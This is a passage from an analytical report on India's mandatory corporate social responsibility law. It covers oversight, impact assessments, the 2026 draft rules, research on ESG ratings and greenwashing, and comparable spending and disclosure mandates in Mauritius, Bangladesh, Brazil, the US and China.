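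The government leaves both oversight and the choice of projects to company boards. Harsh Malhotra, the junior minister for corporate affairs, told Parliament in February 2026 that CSR is a "Board-driven process". Jumde concludes from the disclosures that board oversight is not enough, and argues for an independent body to audit and assess companies' CSR.

### Registering the charities

The ministry has done more to check the organizations that receive the money. In 2021 it began requiring any outside organization that runs CSR projects to register with it using Form CSR-1. ICAI's *Handbook on Certification of Form CSR 1* (2021), written for the accountants who certify the form, presents the requirement as part of an effort to increase monitoring of how companies spend CSR funds.

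A revised form took effect on 14 July 2025, and an organization now needs a new registration number before it can take on new projects. According to Smile Foundation, the organization must have tax registration as a charity, approval for its donors to claim tax deductions, three years of experience in CSR-type work, audited accounts and a professional's certificate. Old registrations remain valid for projects already under way.

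These conditions should keep out charities that are new or exist only on paper. They would do less against an established charity that takes a commission and sends the money back to the donor. The education trust in the Supreme Court case had its tax registration when it sent back the bogus donations. The three-year requirement also does not apply to an organization that the donor company set up, such as a company foundation.

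### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is an independent study of what a finished CSR project achieved. It is the only part of the reporting system that covers whether anyone benefited, and few companies have to commission one. A company must do so only if its CSR obligation averaged at least Rs 10 crore over the previous three years, and then only for projects that cost at least Rs 1 crore and ended at least a year before the study.

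A 2% obligation of Rs 10 crore implies average profits of about Rs 500 crore. The manufacturer's average profits, at Rs 80 crore, are far below that. Even at the largest companies, a project of average size would be exempt, because Rs 56 lakh is little more than half the minimum.

The company chooses and pays the assessor, and it can count part of the cost toward the 2% it owes. The 2021 rules capped that part at 5% of the year's CSR spending or Rs 50 lakh, whichever was less. Since September 2022 the cap has been 2% or Rs 50 lakh, whichever is higher. A company that spends Rs 10 crore can still count up to Rs 50 lakh, but one that spends Rs 100 crore can now count up to Rs 2 crore instead of Rs 50 lakh. Within the cap, an assessment costs shareholders nothing extra because the money comes out of the required CSR spending.

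Little is known about the quality of the assessments, and the rule gives reason to doubt it. It requires an "independent agency" but does not define independence or specify a method. An assessor could visit the manufacturer's classrooms, find 40 more pupils than before and report a success. To know whether the classrooms caused the increase, the assessor would have to look at similar schools that did not receive any, which the rule does not require. An assessor who hopes for more work from the same client also has a reason not to examine the project closely.

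Honest companies also find it hard to measure the effect of their CSR. Taneja's study reports that state-owned companies struggle to isolate it because government and other bodies run similar projects in the same places.

Some large companies report no spending on assessment. Bajaj Auto reported zero for 2023–24, but this does not show that it broke the rule, since it may have had no qualifying project that year or may have paid for a study from another budget. Readers cannot tell which from the published totals.

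In May 2026 the government allowed companies to put up to 10% of their CSR spending into zero coupon zero principal instruments. These are securities that charities issue on a stock exchange, and they pay no interest and never return the money. A company that buys them does not have to assess what they fund, according to ABCAUS's *Corporate Social Responsibility implementation through zero coupon zero principal instruments*. The board's check and the finance chief's certificate do not apply either, under the Ministry of Corporate Affairs' *Companies (Corporate Social Responsibility Policy) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026).

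### The November 2026 draft

In a notice of 11 November 2026, the ministry proposed dropping the duty for all companies. Comments are open until 11 December, and the changes would take effect only when the government publishes final rules. A company that chose to commission an independent assessment would still have to put it before the board and attach it to the annual CSR report, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s draft CSR rules would change what counts as company spending* (2026).

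The case for the change is that compulsory studies easily become a formality. Srivastava argues in *CSR in India* that the law's original purpose has been lost in over-compliance. Tandon makes a similar point about Indian company law in general, where boards learn to satisfy the letter of a rule. A weak study commissioned only to comply teaches nobody anything, and the money could have paid for more classrooms. Companies that want to know whether their projects work will presumably keep evaluating them without a mandate.

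The companies with the worst projects have the least reason to commission a study, and the draft makes this problem worse by keeping the publication rule. A board that suspects a project has failed could avoid publishing the proof by not commissioning a study. Readers would then see mostly studies of projects that companies already expected to look good. Companies should not be able to bury bad results, but the publication rule prevents this much better when studies are mandatory.

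Ending the present duty might sacrifice less knowledge than it seems, because the duty is so narrow and loosely specified. But the draft keeps the duty's main weakness, which is that the company chooses and pays the assessor, and would also let the company decide whether to have an assessment at all. If the ministry instead picked finished projects at random and assigned the assessors, the rule would produce fewer but more trustworthy studies.

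The rest of the draft is stricter about what counts as CSR, excluding one-off events, money for government schemes, contributions to an organization's corpus (its permanent endowment), and gifts of a company's own products or services except in disaster relief. Ministry guidance already covers several of these points, and the draft would put them into the rules.

Such exclusions could make the spending figures more informative. A drug company that gives away its own medicine can value it at the shop price, which may be many times what it cost to make. Money paid into an endowment is hard to trace to any project. Amit Agarwal of the advisory firm Nangia & Co argues in Business Standard's *MCA seeks to broaden scope of CSR spending* (2026) that companies have often used free products to promote their brands. By contrast, the parliamentary committee on the 2026 Bill proposed letting small companies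 give goods instead of cash.

The draft would also expand the list of eligible causes in Schedule VII to name mental health, telemedicine, clean energy, career counselling and young people's participation in the Prime Minister Internship Scheme, under which companies take on interns. Business Standard notes that companies could then use CSR money for the interns who join them. Priya Naik, who runs the CSR organization Samhita, welcomes the youth measures but wants the list to keep its explicit mention of livelihood projects, which the draft drops. Because interns do some work for the company that pays them, a reader of the filings would have trouble telling whether the company was training young people or using CSR money to hire more cheaply.

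### What the reports made possible

Before the law, few companies reported any figures for social or environmental spending. State-owned companies published CSR reports, but these were mostly narrative. The mandated filings have gaps, but a few years later they allowed Cramer et al. and Singh to analyze hundreds of thousands of projects. These records made it possible to measure how strongly the money favors richer states or a company's home area.

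Crisil (2025), an Indian ratings and research firm, used listed companies' annual reports to find that those headquartered in Maharashtra and New Delhi accounted for 61% of CSR spending. Sattva Consulting's *The State of CSR in India* (2024) breaks down nine years of spending by region, cause and industry.

The data still need a lot of cleaning before anyone can use them. The portal treats each registered company separately, so a family business group with 20 companies appears as 20 unconnected donors. The industry codes in companies' registration numbers are often wrong, so Sattva had to reclassify the biggest spenders to get 80% to 90% of the money into the right industry.

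The records were most useful when researchers combined them with data that did not come from the companies. The study of schools used a government census, but it had to leave out projects that companies had described as statewide or nationwide. Companies know which districts are covered by the projects they fund. If every entry had to list those districts and the amount spent in each, outsiders could check much more of the spending, with almost no extra work for the companies.

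## Did firms behave better, or did the law help them greenwash?

Both probably happened. Outside ratings of large Indian companies rose after Section 135, mainly at companies that did more than the law required, though part of the rise may reflect better reporting. The evidence that the law encouraged greenwashing is weaker, consisting mostly of anecdotes about individual companies, one widely quoted percentage, and conflicting studies of energy use.

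### A company can comply and change nothing

Suppose the manufacturer from earlier sections wants to stop releasing waste into the river, and a treatment plant would cost Rs 1.6 crore, the same amount the company owes in CSR. Neither the plant nor safer machines for the company's own workers would count toward the 2%, but a clinic downstream would. Because the company must spend Rs 1.6 crore outside the business anyway, the clinic would cost it nothing extra and the treatment plant another Rs 1.6 crore.

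The exclusion makes sense because, if factory improvements counted, companies would report upgrades they had already planned, and little of the reported money would be additional. It protects against this relabelling, but it also gives up any direct hold on how companies run their businesses. Indonesia's 2007 law covers a firm's own operations. Fujisaki found that the government's environmental ratings of covered firms improved by about half a standard deviation relative to other firms, with no fall in average profits, although more of the younger firms closed.

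In India, then, better conduct could only be a side effect of the law. A board that has to discuss social problems every year might start asking about the problems its own factory causes, or it might decide that funding a clinic is enough.

### What happened to companies' ratings

Anantharaman, Manchiraju and Misra (2026), in *Beyond disclosure*, tested for a side effect using ESG ratings, which are outside agencies' scores of a firm's environmental, social and governance performance. Manchiraju also co-wrote the study that found a 4.1% fall in share prices, so he had no record of favoring the law. A 2023 draft of *Beyond disclosure* sets out the method and most of the numbers below.

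Every Indian company that the ratings agency Sustainalytics covered was large enough to fall under the law, which left no Indian firms to compare them with. The researchers therefore matched 119 Indian companies with 119 foreign ones that were similar in 2014 in industry, size, profitability, existing rating and several other respects. The 238 firms came from 32 countries. Using a difference-in-differences method, the researchers compared the change in the Indian firms' ratings between 2011–2014 and 2015–2018 with the change in the foreign firms' ratings.

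Ratings run from 0 to 100 and averaged about 57. Indian companies gained 3.1 points relative to their matches, about a third of a standard deviation. They gained 4.9 points on the environment and 3.9 on social matters, but the gain on governance was too small to distinguish from chance. This pattern fits the law, since Schedule VII lists social and environmental causes but not board practices. Ratings from a second agency, Refinitiv, showed the same pattern and a slightly larger overall gain.

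Indian firms' ratings rose about 5 points relative to those of Chinese or American firms, but only 2.5 relative to those of firms in the European Union, which had adopted its own rule on social and environmental disclosure in 2014. Anantharaman and colleagues take the 2.5 points as a sign that India's law achieved more than disclosure alone. The smaller gain against EU firms also suggests that a disclosure rule can raise ratings without a requirement to spend 2% of profit.

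### Which companies improved

The 2023 draft sorts the Indian companies by their CSR spending before and after the law. The gains were concentrated among companies that had spent little before the law and much more after it.

| CSR spending, as a share of profit | Share of the Indian sample | Average before the law | Average after | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing before or after | 7% | 0% | 0% | None |
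| Nothing before, under 2% after | 29% | 0% | 1.4% | +3.0 (weak evidence) |
| Under 2% before and after | 29% | 0.6% | 1.4% | +1.6 (weak evidence) |
| Under 2% before, over 2% after | 29% | 0.7% | 3.3% | +5.2 |
| Over 2% before and after | 6% | 6.0% | 3.3% | No reliable change |

The companies that never spent anything on CSR provide a check, because their ratings should also have risen if something unrelated to CSR had lifted the ratings of all Indian firms. But there are only about eight of them, so the check can't rule out much.

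The most generous companies are harder to explain, because they cut their spending almost in half and their ratings did not reliably fall. Anantharaman and colleagues suggest that some of the cut was only on paper, because companies used to count gifts to temples and political parties, which the law does not accept as CSR. Ratings may also depend less on the money than on the policies and staff a company acquires when it first takes CSR seriously.

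Gains also varied with where the money went. About 44% of the sample gave to the Prime Minister's relief fund or a government project, and 36% gave through a trust owned by the company's controlling family. Companies that gave to government causes gained about 1.7 points, compared with 4.2 for those that didn't, and the gap for family trusts was similar. The evidence for both gaps is weak, and raters may just dislike this kind of giving. The researchers acknowledge that some family trusts do excellent work and that some companies gave to relief funds because there had been a disaster.

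Their examples of better spending are Asian Paints' training courses for painters, Colgate-Palmolive's lessons for children on dental care and Dabur's programs to protect the herbs that go into its medicines. Companies probably run such projects well because they know the subject. But some of these projects may also increase sales, since painters choose paint and children who learn to brush with Colgate may buy it for decades. The 2021 ban on counting marketing as CSR still leaves a lot of room for projects that both serve the public and promote a company's products.

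### The committee may matter more than the money

The law's requirement for a CSR committee attracted much less attention than its 2% spending requirement. Anantharaman and colleagues gave committees one point for each of three features: a member with education or experience in social work or a similar field, independent directors in at least half the seats, and an independent chair.

Ratings did not improve at companies whose committees scored zero, meaning they had no expert, no independent members and no independent chair. Each point on the committee score added about 2.4 points to the rating gain, so companies with all three features gained around 7. Having an expert made the biggest difference (5.5 points), followed by independent members (4.0) and an independent chair (3.4).

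Many committees had none of these features. The share is 43% in the draft's introduction but 32% in its detailed results. The lower figure is probably right because it comes with a full breakdown: 30% of committees had one feature, 14% had two and 25% had three.

A committee that scores zero can still be legal, because the law normally requires only one independent director. A founder could chair the committee, appoint a relative and add one outsider with no experience of social projects. The researchers' category of superficial compliance therefore includes companies that did everything the law required, and the gains went largely to companies that voluntarily did more. Lawmakers who want such committees to work, whether for CSR or for AI safety, could require an expert member and an independent chair.

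That advice assumes the committee caused the improvement, which the researchers say they have not proved. Companies chose whom to appoint. A chief executive who cared about social responsibility might have raised the CSR budget, found an expert for the committee and cleaned up the factory, and the law may have had nothing to do with the cleanup. Anantharaman and colleagues think it unlikely that a hidden factor improved only the companies that complied in substance, but a committed chief executive is such a factor. *Family Ownership and CSR Overspending*, a separate study of firms that spend more than 2%, also treats the committee as a channel through which family owners pursue their own aims.

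### Better conduct or better paperwork?

The overall gain of 3.1 points is less vulnerable to this problem, since the law covered every Indian company in the sample. But other changes affecting large Indian companies around 2014 could have caused the gain.

Another reporting rule is one possible explanation. India's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), made business responsibility reports compulsory in 2012 (IIM Bangalore, 2026). Many of the companies that Sustainalytics rated would have been filing these reports just as the CSR law arrived. Raters can only score what they can find, so a company that starts to publish its policies may get a higher score without changing anything else.

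The timing also raises doubts, because more than half of the gain came in 2014, before the spending duty took effect. Relative to their foreign matches, Indian companies fell by 1.3 points between 2011 and 2013, rose by almost 3 points in 2014, and gained another 2 points by 2017. They may have acted early, since Parliament had passed the law in August 2013.

Anantharaman and colleagues knew that ratings might reward good intentions, so they split the scores into policies, disclosure, programs and performance. Scores clearly improved for disclosure and for programs, a category that covers whistleblower and diversity schemes, which a company can announce without much effort. Performance, which mostly reflects scandals and other bad incidents, improved less, and chance alone would produce a gain at least that large between 5% and 10% of the time. The draft calls this gain marginally significant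 on one page and significant on the next.

The version published in *Review of Accounting Studies* in March 2026 makes a stronger case. According to its abstract, the gains were largest in community engagement and care for natural resources, and measures of waste and resource use also improved. Better waste figures would be real evidence about conduct. The gain in community engagement is weaker evidence, because a law that makes companies pay for village projects will raise that score almost automatically.

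Samarawickrama, Biswas and Roberts (2024), in *Mandatory CSR regulations and social disclosure*, found that the quality of the CSR committee helps to explain how the mandate led companies to disclose more about social matters. That fits Anantharaman and colleagues' committee results, but it is equally consistent with the committee's expert writing a better report.

Most likely, the law prompted some large companies to take social and environmental questions more seriously, and ratings exaggerate how much their behavior changed. We can conclude little from this about the thousands of smaller companies that no agency rates.

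### How strong is the evidence of greenwashing?

To show that a firm is greenwashing, a researcher needs to measure both what it claims and what it does. A firm that funds schools and pollutes a river is not greenwashing if it never suggests that the schools make it a responsible firm. Few Indian studies measure both well.

Several researchers have judged companies' conduct by comparing their CSR spending with their energy intensity, which is power and fuel costs as a share of sales. If CSR went along with genuine care for the environment, companies that spent more on it should use less energy per rupee of sales.

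Studies disagree on whether companies that spend more on CSR use energy more efficiently. Among 2,843 Indian manufacturers between 2015 and 2022, higher CSR spending went with higher energy intensity, which has led to talk of greenwashing. Sahoo, Sahu and Malakar (2025) found the opposite among Indian manufacturers in every version of their model. IIT Madras' *A responsible responsibility* reports that iron and steel companies that spent more on CSR between 2009 and 2021 were more energy-efficient. Prasad, Mishra and Bapat's *Corporate social responsibility and environmental sustainability* (2019) found no overall link among 100 large listed companies, but lower energy intensity at the higher spenders in polluting industries. Its data run from 2009–10 to 2014–15, so only the last year falls under the law.

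The result that looks like greenwashing may have a simpler explanation. Both CSR and energy costs were measured as shares of sales, so a bad year for sales can push both up. Suppose a steelmaker's sales fall from Rs 100 crore to Rs 80 crore. It has to keep its furnaces hot, so its energy bill falls only from Rs 10 crore to Rs 9 crore. It still owes Rs 20 lakh of CSR, because that depends on the profits of earlier years. Its energy intensity rises from 10% to 11.25% of sales and its CSR from 0.2% to 0.25%, although it has not become any less responsible. The period included the pandemic, when this probably happened to many companies.

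In the studies with the opposite result, the efficiency may have nothing to do with CSR, because profitable companies can afford both more CSR and newer machines. None of these comparisons can show whether the law changed how companies use energy.

The most quoted figure comes from *Greenwashing in the Indian corporate landscape* (Gidage, Bhide and Bilan, 2025), which studied companies in the Nifty 50, an index of India's largest listed firms. According to the law firm Khurana & Khurana, the study found signs of greenwashing at 54% of 48 companies, with energy companies scoring worst.

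The 54% is hard to interpret because Gidage and colleagues built their measure from existing ESG scores. Studies of this kind often score a company's disclosure and its performance relative to its peers, subtract the second from the first, and count a positive result as greenwashing. If Gidage and colleagues did this, roughly half of any group of companies would count as greenwashers, however honest they all were, and 54% would be close to what the method would produce anyway. The ranking of industries would still show which ones disclose more, relative to their performance, than others.

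Researchers at MPDNLU, a law university in Madhya Pradesh, examined Adani Enterprises, Vedanta and Infosys in detail. They chose companies ranging from those that had reputational crises while holding high ESG scores to those whose scores matched their governance. The cases show that a company can have a good score and serious trouble at the same time, which is another reason for caution about the rise in Indian ratings, though three hand-picked companies can't show how common this is.

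### What polluting and tobacco companies fund

Sattva's *A decade of green spending* (2026) found that companies in high-pollution sectors gave a smaller share of their CSR money to the environment than consumer-goods companies and carmakers did. Polluters that wanted to look green would presumably have given a larger share.

This counts against the simplest greenwashing story. It also shows that companies are not using CSR to make up for the specific harm they cause. A power company may benefit more from funding a school near its plant, because the people who could block its next permit live there. Consumer brands sell to city shoppers who like to hear about tree planting. In both cases, the company's audience seems to explain its choice of project better than the damage it does, although Sattva's figures cannot prove this.

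The law does not steer polluters' CSR spending toward the people they harm. The 2023 draft of *Beyond disclosure* cites legal scholars Rana and Afsharipour's example of a polluting company that spends its CSR money on a school in a rural area it never affected.

The evidence for tobacco is even thinner. Schedule VII restricts what companies can fund but not which companies can take credit for it, so a cigarette maker can meet its duty by paying for a hospital. Research cited in Khanna's chapter suggests that companies in controversial industries gained value when the government first announced its plan. If so, investors expected the most criticized companies to benefit from an official definition of good works.

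### Making companies report on themselves

SEBI's Business Responsibility and Sustainability Reporting (BRSR) rules cover corporate conduct that Section 135 leaves out. Since 2022–23, they have required the 1,000 largest listed companies to report on their emissions, water and energy use, treatment of workers and governance. The manufacturer's clinic would appear in its CSR report, and the company's emissions would appear in its BRSR report if it were large enough to be covered.

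Sharma (2025) reports in *A quarter of listed Indian companies failed to share emissions data* that 998 of the 1,000 companies filed in 2024, but only 781 gave the emissions data that the rules require. Emissions are the figures most likely to embarrass a heavy polluter.

The reports are improving. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reviewed 300 companies over three years and found notable progress in both the numbers and the descriptions. *Has BRSR Strengthened CSR and Sustainability Practices in India?* (Gupta and Kaur, 2026) also finds that the reports are easier to compare than before, but uneven in depth. More than 80% of firms describe their practices in words, while fewer than 40% give figures for what they invest in sustainability. A team at the Indian School of Business used language models to read the filings and found discrepancies that it thought might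 point to greenwashing, though these can equally come from companies still learning to fill in a long new form.

Whether companies pollute less as a result is much less clear. Gupta and Kaur report that average carbon emissions of listed firms fell by 10% between 2020–21 and 2023–24, and take this as a sign that disclosure encouraged firms to improve. But their study has no comparison group, and 3 of the 10 points came before reporting was compulsory. Staff turnover at the same companies rose by 3 or 4 percentage points between 2020–21 and 2022–23, and Gupta and Kaur suggest that adjusting to the rules may have contributed. A rebound in hiring after the pandemic seems a more likely cause. The emissions figures should be treated with the same caution, since companies had other reasons to cut their energy use, including the price of fuel.

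They also describe Tata Steel, which traced its emissions back to the mines, worked with customers to estimate recycling rates and cut its emissions per unit of output by 10% to 12%. Like the companies with strong CSR committees, Tata Steel went further than the rules required. It may simply have found the new form useful for work it wanted to do.

### Who checks the claims?

Companies can easily use unchecked reports to greenwash, so in 2023 SEBI selected a smaller set of key figures, called BRSR Core, for independent verification. The requirement began with the 150 largest companies and was due to reach all 1,000 by 2026–27, according to *Greenwashing As Corporate Misrepresentation*, a guide by the law firm Fox Mandal. The original standard was "reasonable assurance", a demanding kind of audit.

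In March 2025 SEBI loosened the rules, letting companies choose an "assessment" against industry standards instead of assurance and making reporting on suppliers and customers voluntary. KPMG's *From disclosure to demonstration* (2026) reports that none of the companies it surveyed chose assessment. KPMG sells assurance, and its survey may have reached mostly companies that take the subject seriously, so this is weak evidence about other companies.

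The checks also cover only part of what companies say. Business Today's *Success with disclosure* (2026) reports that just 31.7% of the companies in an analysis from IIM Ahmedabad, a business school, had an outside party assess their sustainability policies. A company may publish a verified emissions figure alongside pages of unverified promises.

In 2024 India's consumer-protection authority issued guidelines on greenwashing in advertising, which MPDNLU describes as the country's first direct step against false environmental claims. SEBI had already issued a circular against greenwashing in 2023, but only for green bonds. Under the 2024 guidelines, a company needs a credible certificate or scientific evidence to call a product "recyclable" or "net-zero", and a clear plan to support any promise about the future. Rajagiri Business School's *Green words grey deeds* gives the penalties for misleading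 advertisements as up to Rs 10 lakh (about $12,500) for a first offence and Rs 50 lakh for repeat offences. A large consumer brand could easily pay either. It is still unclear how often the authority will impose these penalties, so the guidelines are not yet evidence that companies make fewer false claims.

Even strict enforcement would miss the kind of greenwashing that Section 135 makes easiest. If the manufacturer advertises that it built a clinic for 5,000 villagers, the claim is true, and the company can prove it to regulators with receipts, photographs and a filing on a government website. The advertisement misleads readers because it doesn't mention the river.

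### Did the law make CSR more believable?

Panwar, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Did India's CSR Mandate Enhance or Diminish Firm Value?*, take a much more favorable view. They argue that before the law, CSR was a new and vague idea in India, and a public used to corruption distrusted it, so companies could earn little goodwill from it. By defining CSR and requiring it, the government gave companies and the public a shared understanding of what it meant. Companies' claims became more credible, which made it worthwhile to do the work behind them.

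They tested whether investors agreed, using 1,526 listed companies and three methods, including the difference-in-differences and threshold comparisons that other researchers have used. They found that the mandate raised the value of the companies it covered, and that foreign companies gained more. Foreign companies probably had the most to gain from official approval because the Indian public knew them less well.

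The result contradicts the losses that Manchiraju and Rajgopal found, and the choice of dates probably explains much of the difference. In the 2023 draft of *Beyond disclosure*, Panwar and colleagues found that investors reacted positively to news that the government would make its planned strict mandate more flexible. Investors may have welcomed the change because it made CSR more credible. They may also have been relieved that companies could avoid spending the money, which would raise share prices even if nobody trusted CSR any more.

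Customers' behavior fits the credibility argument better. Ghosh and colleagues found that sales rose at companies that the law pushed into CSR, as expected if buyers believed the new claims. However, the generous companies lost some of their advantage once giving became mandatory. The CSR Universe's *Mandatory CSR spend raises cost of equity when seen as compliance*, which describes research from IIM Lucknow, reports that investors treated CSR as a burden when it looked like mere compliance and had more confidence in companies whose projects fitted their business.

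Panwar and colleagues may well be right that the law made CSR claims easier to believe, which would help greenwashers as well as honest companies. Because of the legal definition, the public can trust that a company reporting CSR paid for something on an approved list. Readers are misled if they take this as assurance about the company itself, and the more they trust the definition, the more easily they can make that mistake. Researchers could find out how often this happens by checking pollution-control records for the factories of the companies whose sales or share prices rose most.

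## What happened when other governments required firms to spend or disclose?

Spending requirements in Mauritius, Bangladesh and Brazil have had many of the same problems as India's, although researchers have studied them much less closely. There is better evidence for disclosure requirements, several of which led firms to run safer or cleaner operations, mostly where people could count the harm and penalize firms for a bad record.

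### Mauritius

Mauritius made CSR compulsory before India did. Preston, in a law journal article, traces the duty to high unemployment and other social problems. The government first appealed to companies to give more. When they responded sluggishly, it wrote the duty into its income tax law in 2009. Companies must set aside 2% of their taxable income each year for social causes.

At first, companies chose which causes to fund. The OECD's *Promoting responsible business conduct in Mauritius* reports that the government changed the rules because it had doubts about how companies used the money and whether the spending solved problems on the ground. From January 2019, a company could keep only 25% of the money for its own projects. The other 75% went to the tax authority, which passed it to the National Social Inclusion Foundation, a state body, to distribute among charities. A company with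 an unfinished project could ask to keep up to another 25%, according to the Mauritius Revenue Authority's *Guide on CSR*.

Mauritius has since given companies back some of the control. The state takes 50% of money set aside from January 2026 (Tegally, Xavier and Luckraz 2026, *Doing Business In*). Under Mauritius's 2019 rules, the Indian manufacturer that owes Rs 1.6 crore would have chosen projects for only Rs 40 lakh of it, and under the new rules it could choose them for Rs 80 lakh. India has also moved its duty closer to a tax, but its government takes only the money that companies fail to spend.

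It is unclear whether the state chose better than the companies had. In its second round of funding, the foundation approved 283 projects by 206 charities. By its 2019–20 report, 231 were complete, 43 were still running and 9 had ended early. The foundation visits projects, which is more checking than most Indian projects receive, but completion figures don't show how many people a project helped. *Beyond disclosure* finds no systematic evidence on the effects of the Mauritian duty, and none for South Africa, which pioneered compulsory CSR committees. Mauritius is also hard to study because its duty has no profit threshold like India's, so researchers have few similar exempt companies for comparison.

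The duty does little about how companies treat people. The OECD describes it as philanthropy that is not meant to prevent harm by businesses. Unions and campaign groups have reported that some low-paid migrant workers in Mauritius face debt bondage, unpaid wages and employers who keep their passports. A clothing factory could treat its workers this way and still meet its 2% duty.

### Bangladesh's banks

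Bangladesh's central bank makes CSR compulsory for banks and tells them to spend at least 30% of their CSR money on education. *Economic Implications of Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Fahmida, 2025) looked at how two private banks, Prime Bank and Dutch-Bangla Bank, spent their CSR money between 2011 and 2015.

The education quota may have worked. Prime Bank's figures imply that it spent 23% of its CSR money on education in 2013 and 60% in 2014, the year the central bank issued its circular. Dutch-Bangla Bank was already well above 30%, and its share did not rise that year. One bank's jump is weak evidence, but it resembles how Indian companies moved toward 2% once the law set that figure.

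The environment had no similar quota, and the two banks together spent about 0.3% of their CSR money on it over the five years. Fahmida sees this as a sign that banks use CSR to improve their image. She also found no clear evidence in the two banks' annual reports that they systematically monitored their projects, although the central bank requires banks to review CSR reports before committing new money.

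Dutch-Bangla Bank's CSR spending halved in 2015, but about 70% of the drop was in health spending, where the bank had spent heavily on building a hospital the year before. Fahmida's study is descriptive and covers only two banks, so it cannot show what either would have spent without the rules.

### Brazil's compulsory research

Brazil's requirement that electricity companies spend money on research is the closest precedent for a law that requires technical work. The law, *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2000), requires transmission companies and most generators to spend at least 1% of their net operating revenue on research and development, and distributors at least 0.5%. Generators that use only wind, solar or certain other sources are exempt. The requirement raises about R$2 billion a year, or roughly $400 million at five reais to the dollar. Customers pay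 for it through their electricity bills, so it costs shareholders much less than India's duty does.

Under the law, companies spend 40% of the money on their own projects, supervised by the electricity regulator, ANEEL. Another 40% goes to a national science fund and 20% to the energy ministry.

Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, found that very little of the government's share went to electricity research. Between 2011 and 2019, the ministry spent 2.3% of its money on it. The TCU puts the science fund's figure at 2.8%, although the yearly amounts it lists add up to nearly 5%. The rest went to other science programs or improved the government's budget balance. Mauritius sends CSR money through the state because it doubted companies' choices, but in Brazil only the companies' portion paid for much electricity research.

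Even so, the companies spent far too little before 2011. Between 2011 and 2019 they spent R$5.25 billion, more than the R$4.77 billion that fell due, but interest on the earlier unspent money kept adding to what they owed. By the end of 2019 they had a backlog of R$3.1 billion, of which R$1.7 billion was overdue. ANEEL introduced penalties in 2016, but the backlog kept growing. During the pandemic the government decided to use uncommitted research money to hold down electricity prices, and the TCU found no proper study of how this would affect research.

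### Was Brazil's research new and useful?

The program produced more science than technology. By ANEEL's count, about 10,000 researchers took part over 12 years. They published some 4,900 papers, and the projects led to 1,637 postgraduate qualifications. But about 4,200 approved projects yielded only 325 patents and licenses, or about one for every 13. GESEL (2023), an electricity research group in Rio de Janeiro, also concludes that the program encouraged a culture of innovation but brought few technologies to commercial scale. It mainly blames the industry's lack of experience with such investment.

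Patents are an imperfect measure, because a better way to forecast demand may be valuable without being patentable. Some companies also said maintaining a patent brings in little money and adds paperwork.

The TCU's more serious criticism was that some projects solved only the company's own problems. Examples include a remote call center, a single sign-on system, a more efficient cooling tower at one power plant, and software to update customer records. The auditors judged these projects by their titles alone, and at least one, on reducing transformer failures, could plausibly help other distributors. But *Programa de P&D da Aneel* (Castro, Cassiolato and colleagues, 2022), a far more detailed study of the program, also found that companies favored short-term internal problems. The electricity companies paid for that study with the program's money, so its criticism is more believable than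 praise would have been.

A company might well have improved its cooling tower without the law. If so, the requirement relabeled ordinary engineering as research, and customers paid for it through a special charge. The audit does not estimate how much of the spending would not have happened without the law. Exempt wind and solar companies are an obvious comparison group, but they differ from large hydroelectric companies in many other ways.

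In Brazil, ANEEL scores each finished project from 1 to 5 on originality, usefulness, relevance and cost, and refuses to count some of the spending if the final score is below 3. In a random sample of 60 project files, the TCU found that ANEEL had refused some costs in 14. India has no similar test of a CSR project's quality.

But ANEEL took an average of 891 days to assess a project in the sample, when the limit was 120. Its team of twelve, which also ran another program, tracked about 6,000 projects in a spreadsheet. The results usually stayed private, even when nobody had applied for a patent, so other companies could not use them and outside experts could not judge them.

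The timing of the checks also affects what companies do. Until 2007 ANEEL approved every project in advance. That took a lot of staff time, and few people looked at what the projects had achieved. Since 2008 it has usually assessed them only at the end. ANEEL argues that companies now choose projects more carefully. Its evidence is that the average project has grown from R$434,000 to R$1.2 million, though some of that growth is inflation. Castro and colleagues found that late assessment also makes companies cautious, because they don't know whether ANEEL will accept a project until they have paid for it.

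The TCU praised one alternative, the strategic call, in which ANEEL consults other public bodies, names a problem that affects the whole industry and assesses proposals before work begins. Calls on solar power in 2011, energy storage in 2016 and electric vehicles in 2018 led companies to spend well above the legal minimum while those projects were running. Companies working together on a shared problem also have less room to spend the money on call centers. Brazil has since revised its general rules to cover work closer to the market and to measure impact, according to the IEA's *PROPDI*.

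### When disclosure changed what firms did

Many more governments require companies to report than to spend. *Beyond disclosure* cites a 2016 count of 400 sustainability reporting rules and guidelines in 64 countries, more than two-thirds of them mandatory. For a few of these rules, researchers have compared firms that had to disclose with firms that did not.

American mines provide one of the cleanest tests of mandatory disclosure. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made companies that file with the US securities regulator include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records online, so the law only put them where investors and senior managers would see them. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose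 owners did not have to file. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9%, so the companies seem to have given up some output for safety.

Reported injuries and citations both fell. Companies have some control over which injuries they report, but government inspectors issue the citations. An explosion that killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine in April 2010 may have made listed companies more careful even without the disclosure rule. Christensen and colleagues think that greater awareness of safety explains the results better than new information does. An executive who must sign a filing listing dangerous conditions at a mine has a good reason to ask about them.

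In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the US workplace safety agency, OSHA. Starting in 2009, OSHA publicized inspections that led to fines above a set amount, typically $40,000. Johnson used regression discontinuity to compare the effects of fines just above and just below that amount. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release. Employers seem to have feared the reaction of their own workers, who could complain, organize or leave.

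The evidence from China is broader but less certain. In 2008, its stock exchanges began requiring certain listed companies to publish CSR reports, but not to spend anything on CSR. Chen, Hung and Wang (2018), in *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities*, compared these companies with other listed companies before and after the rule. The covered companies became less profitable, and the cities most affected by the rule had lower industrial wastewater and sulfur dioxide emissions. This suggests companies paid for real changes. But the government was also pressing cities to meet pollution targets in those years, perhaps hardest in the cities where large listed companies were based.

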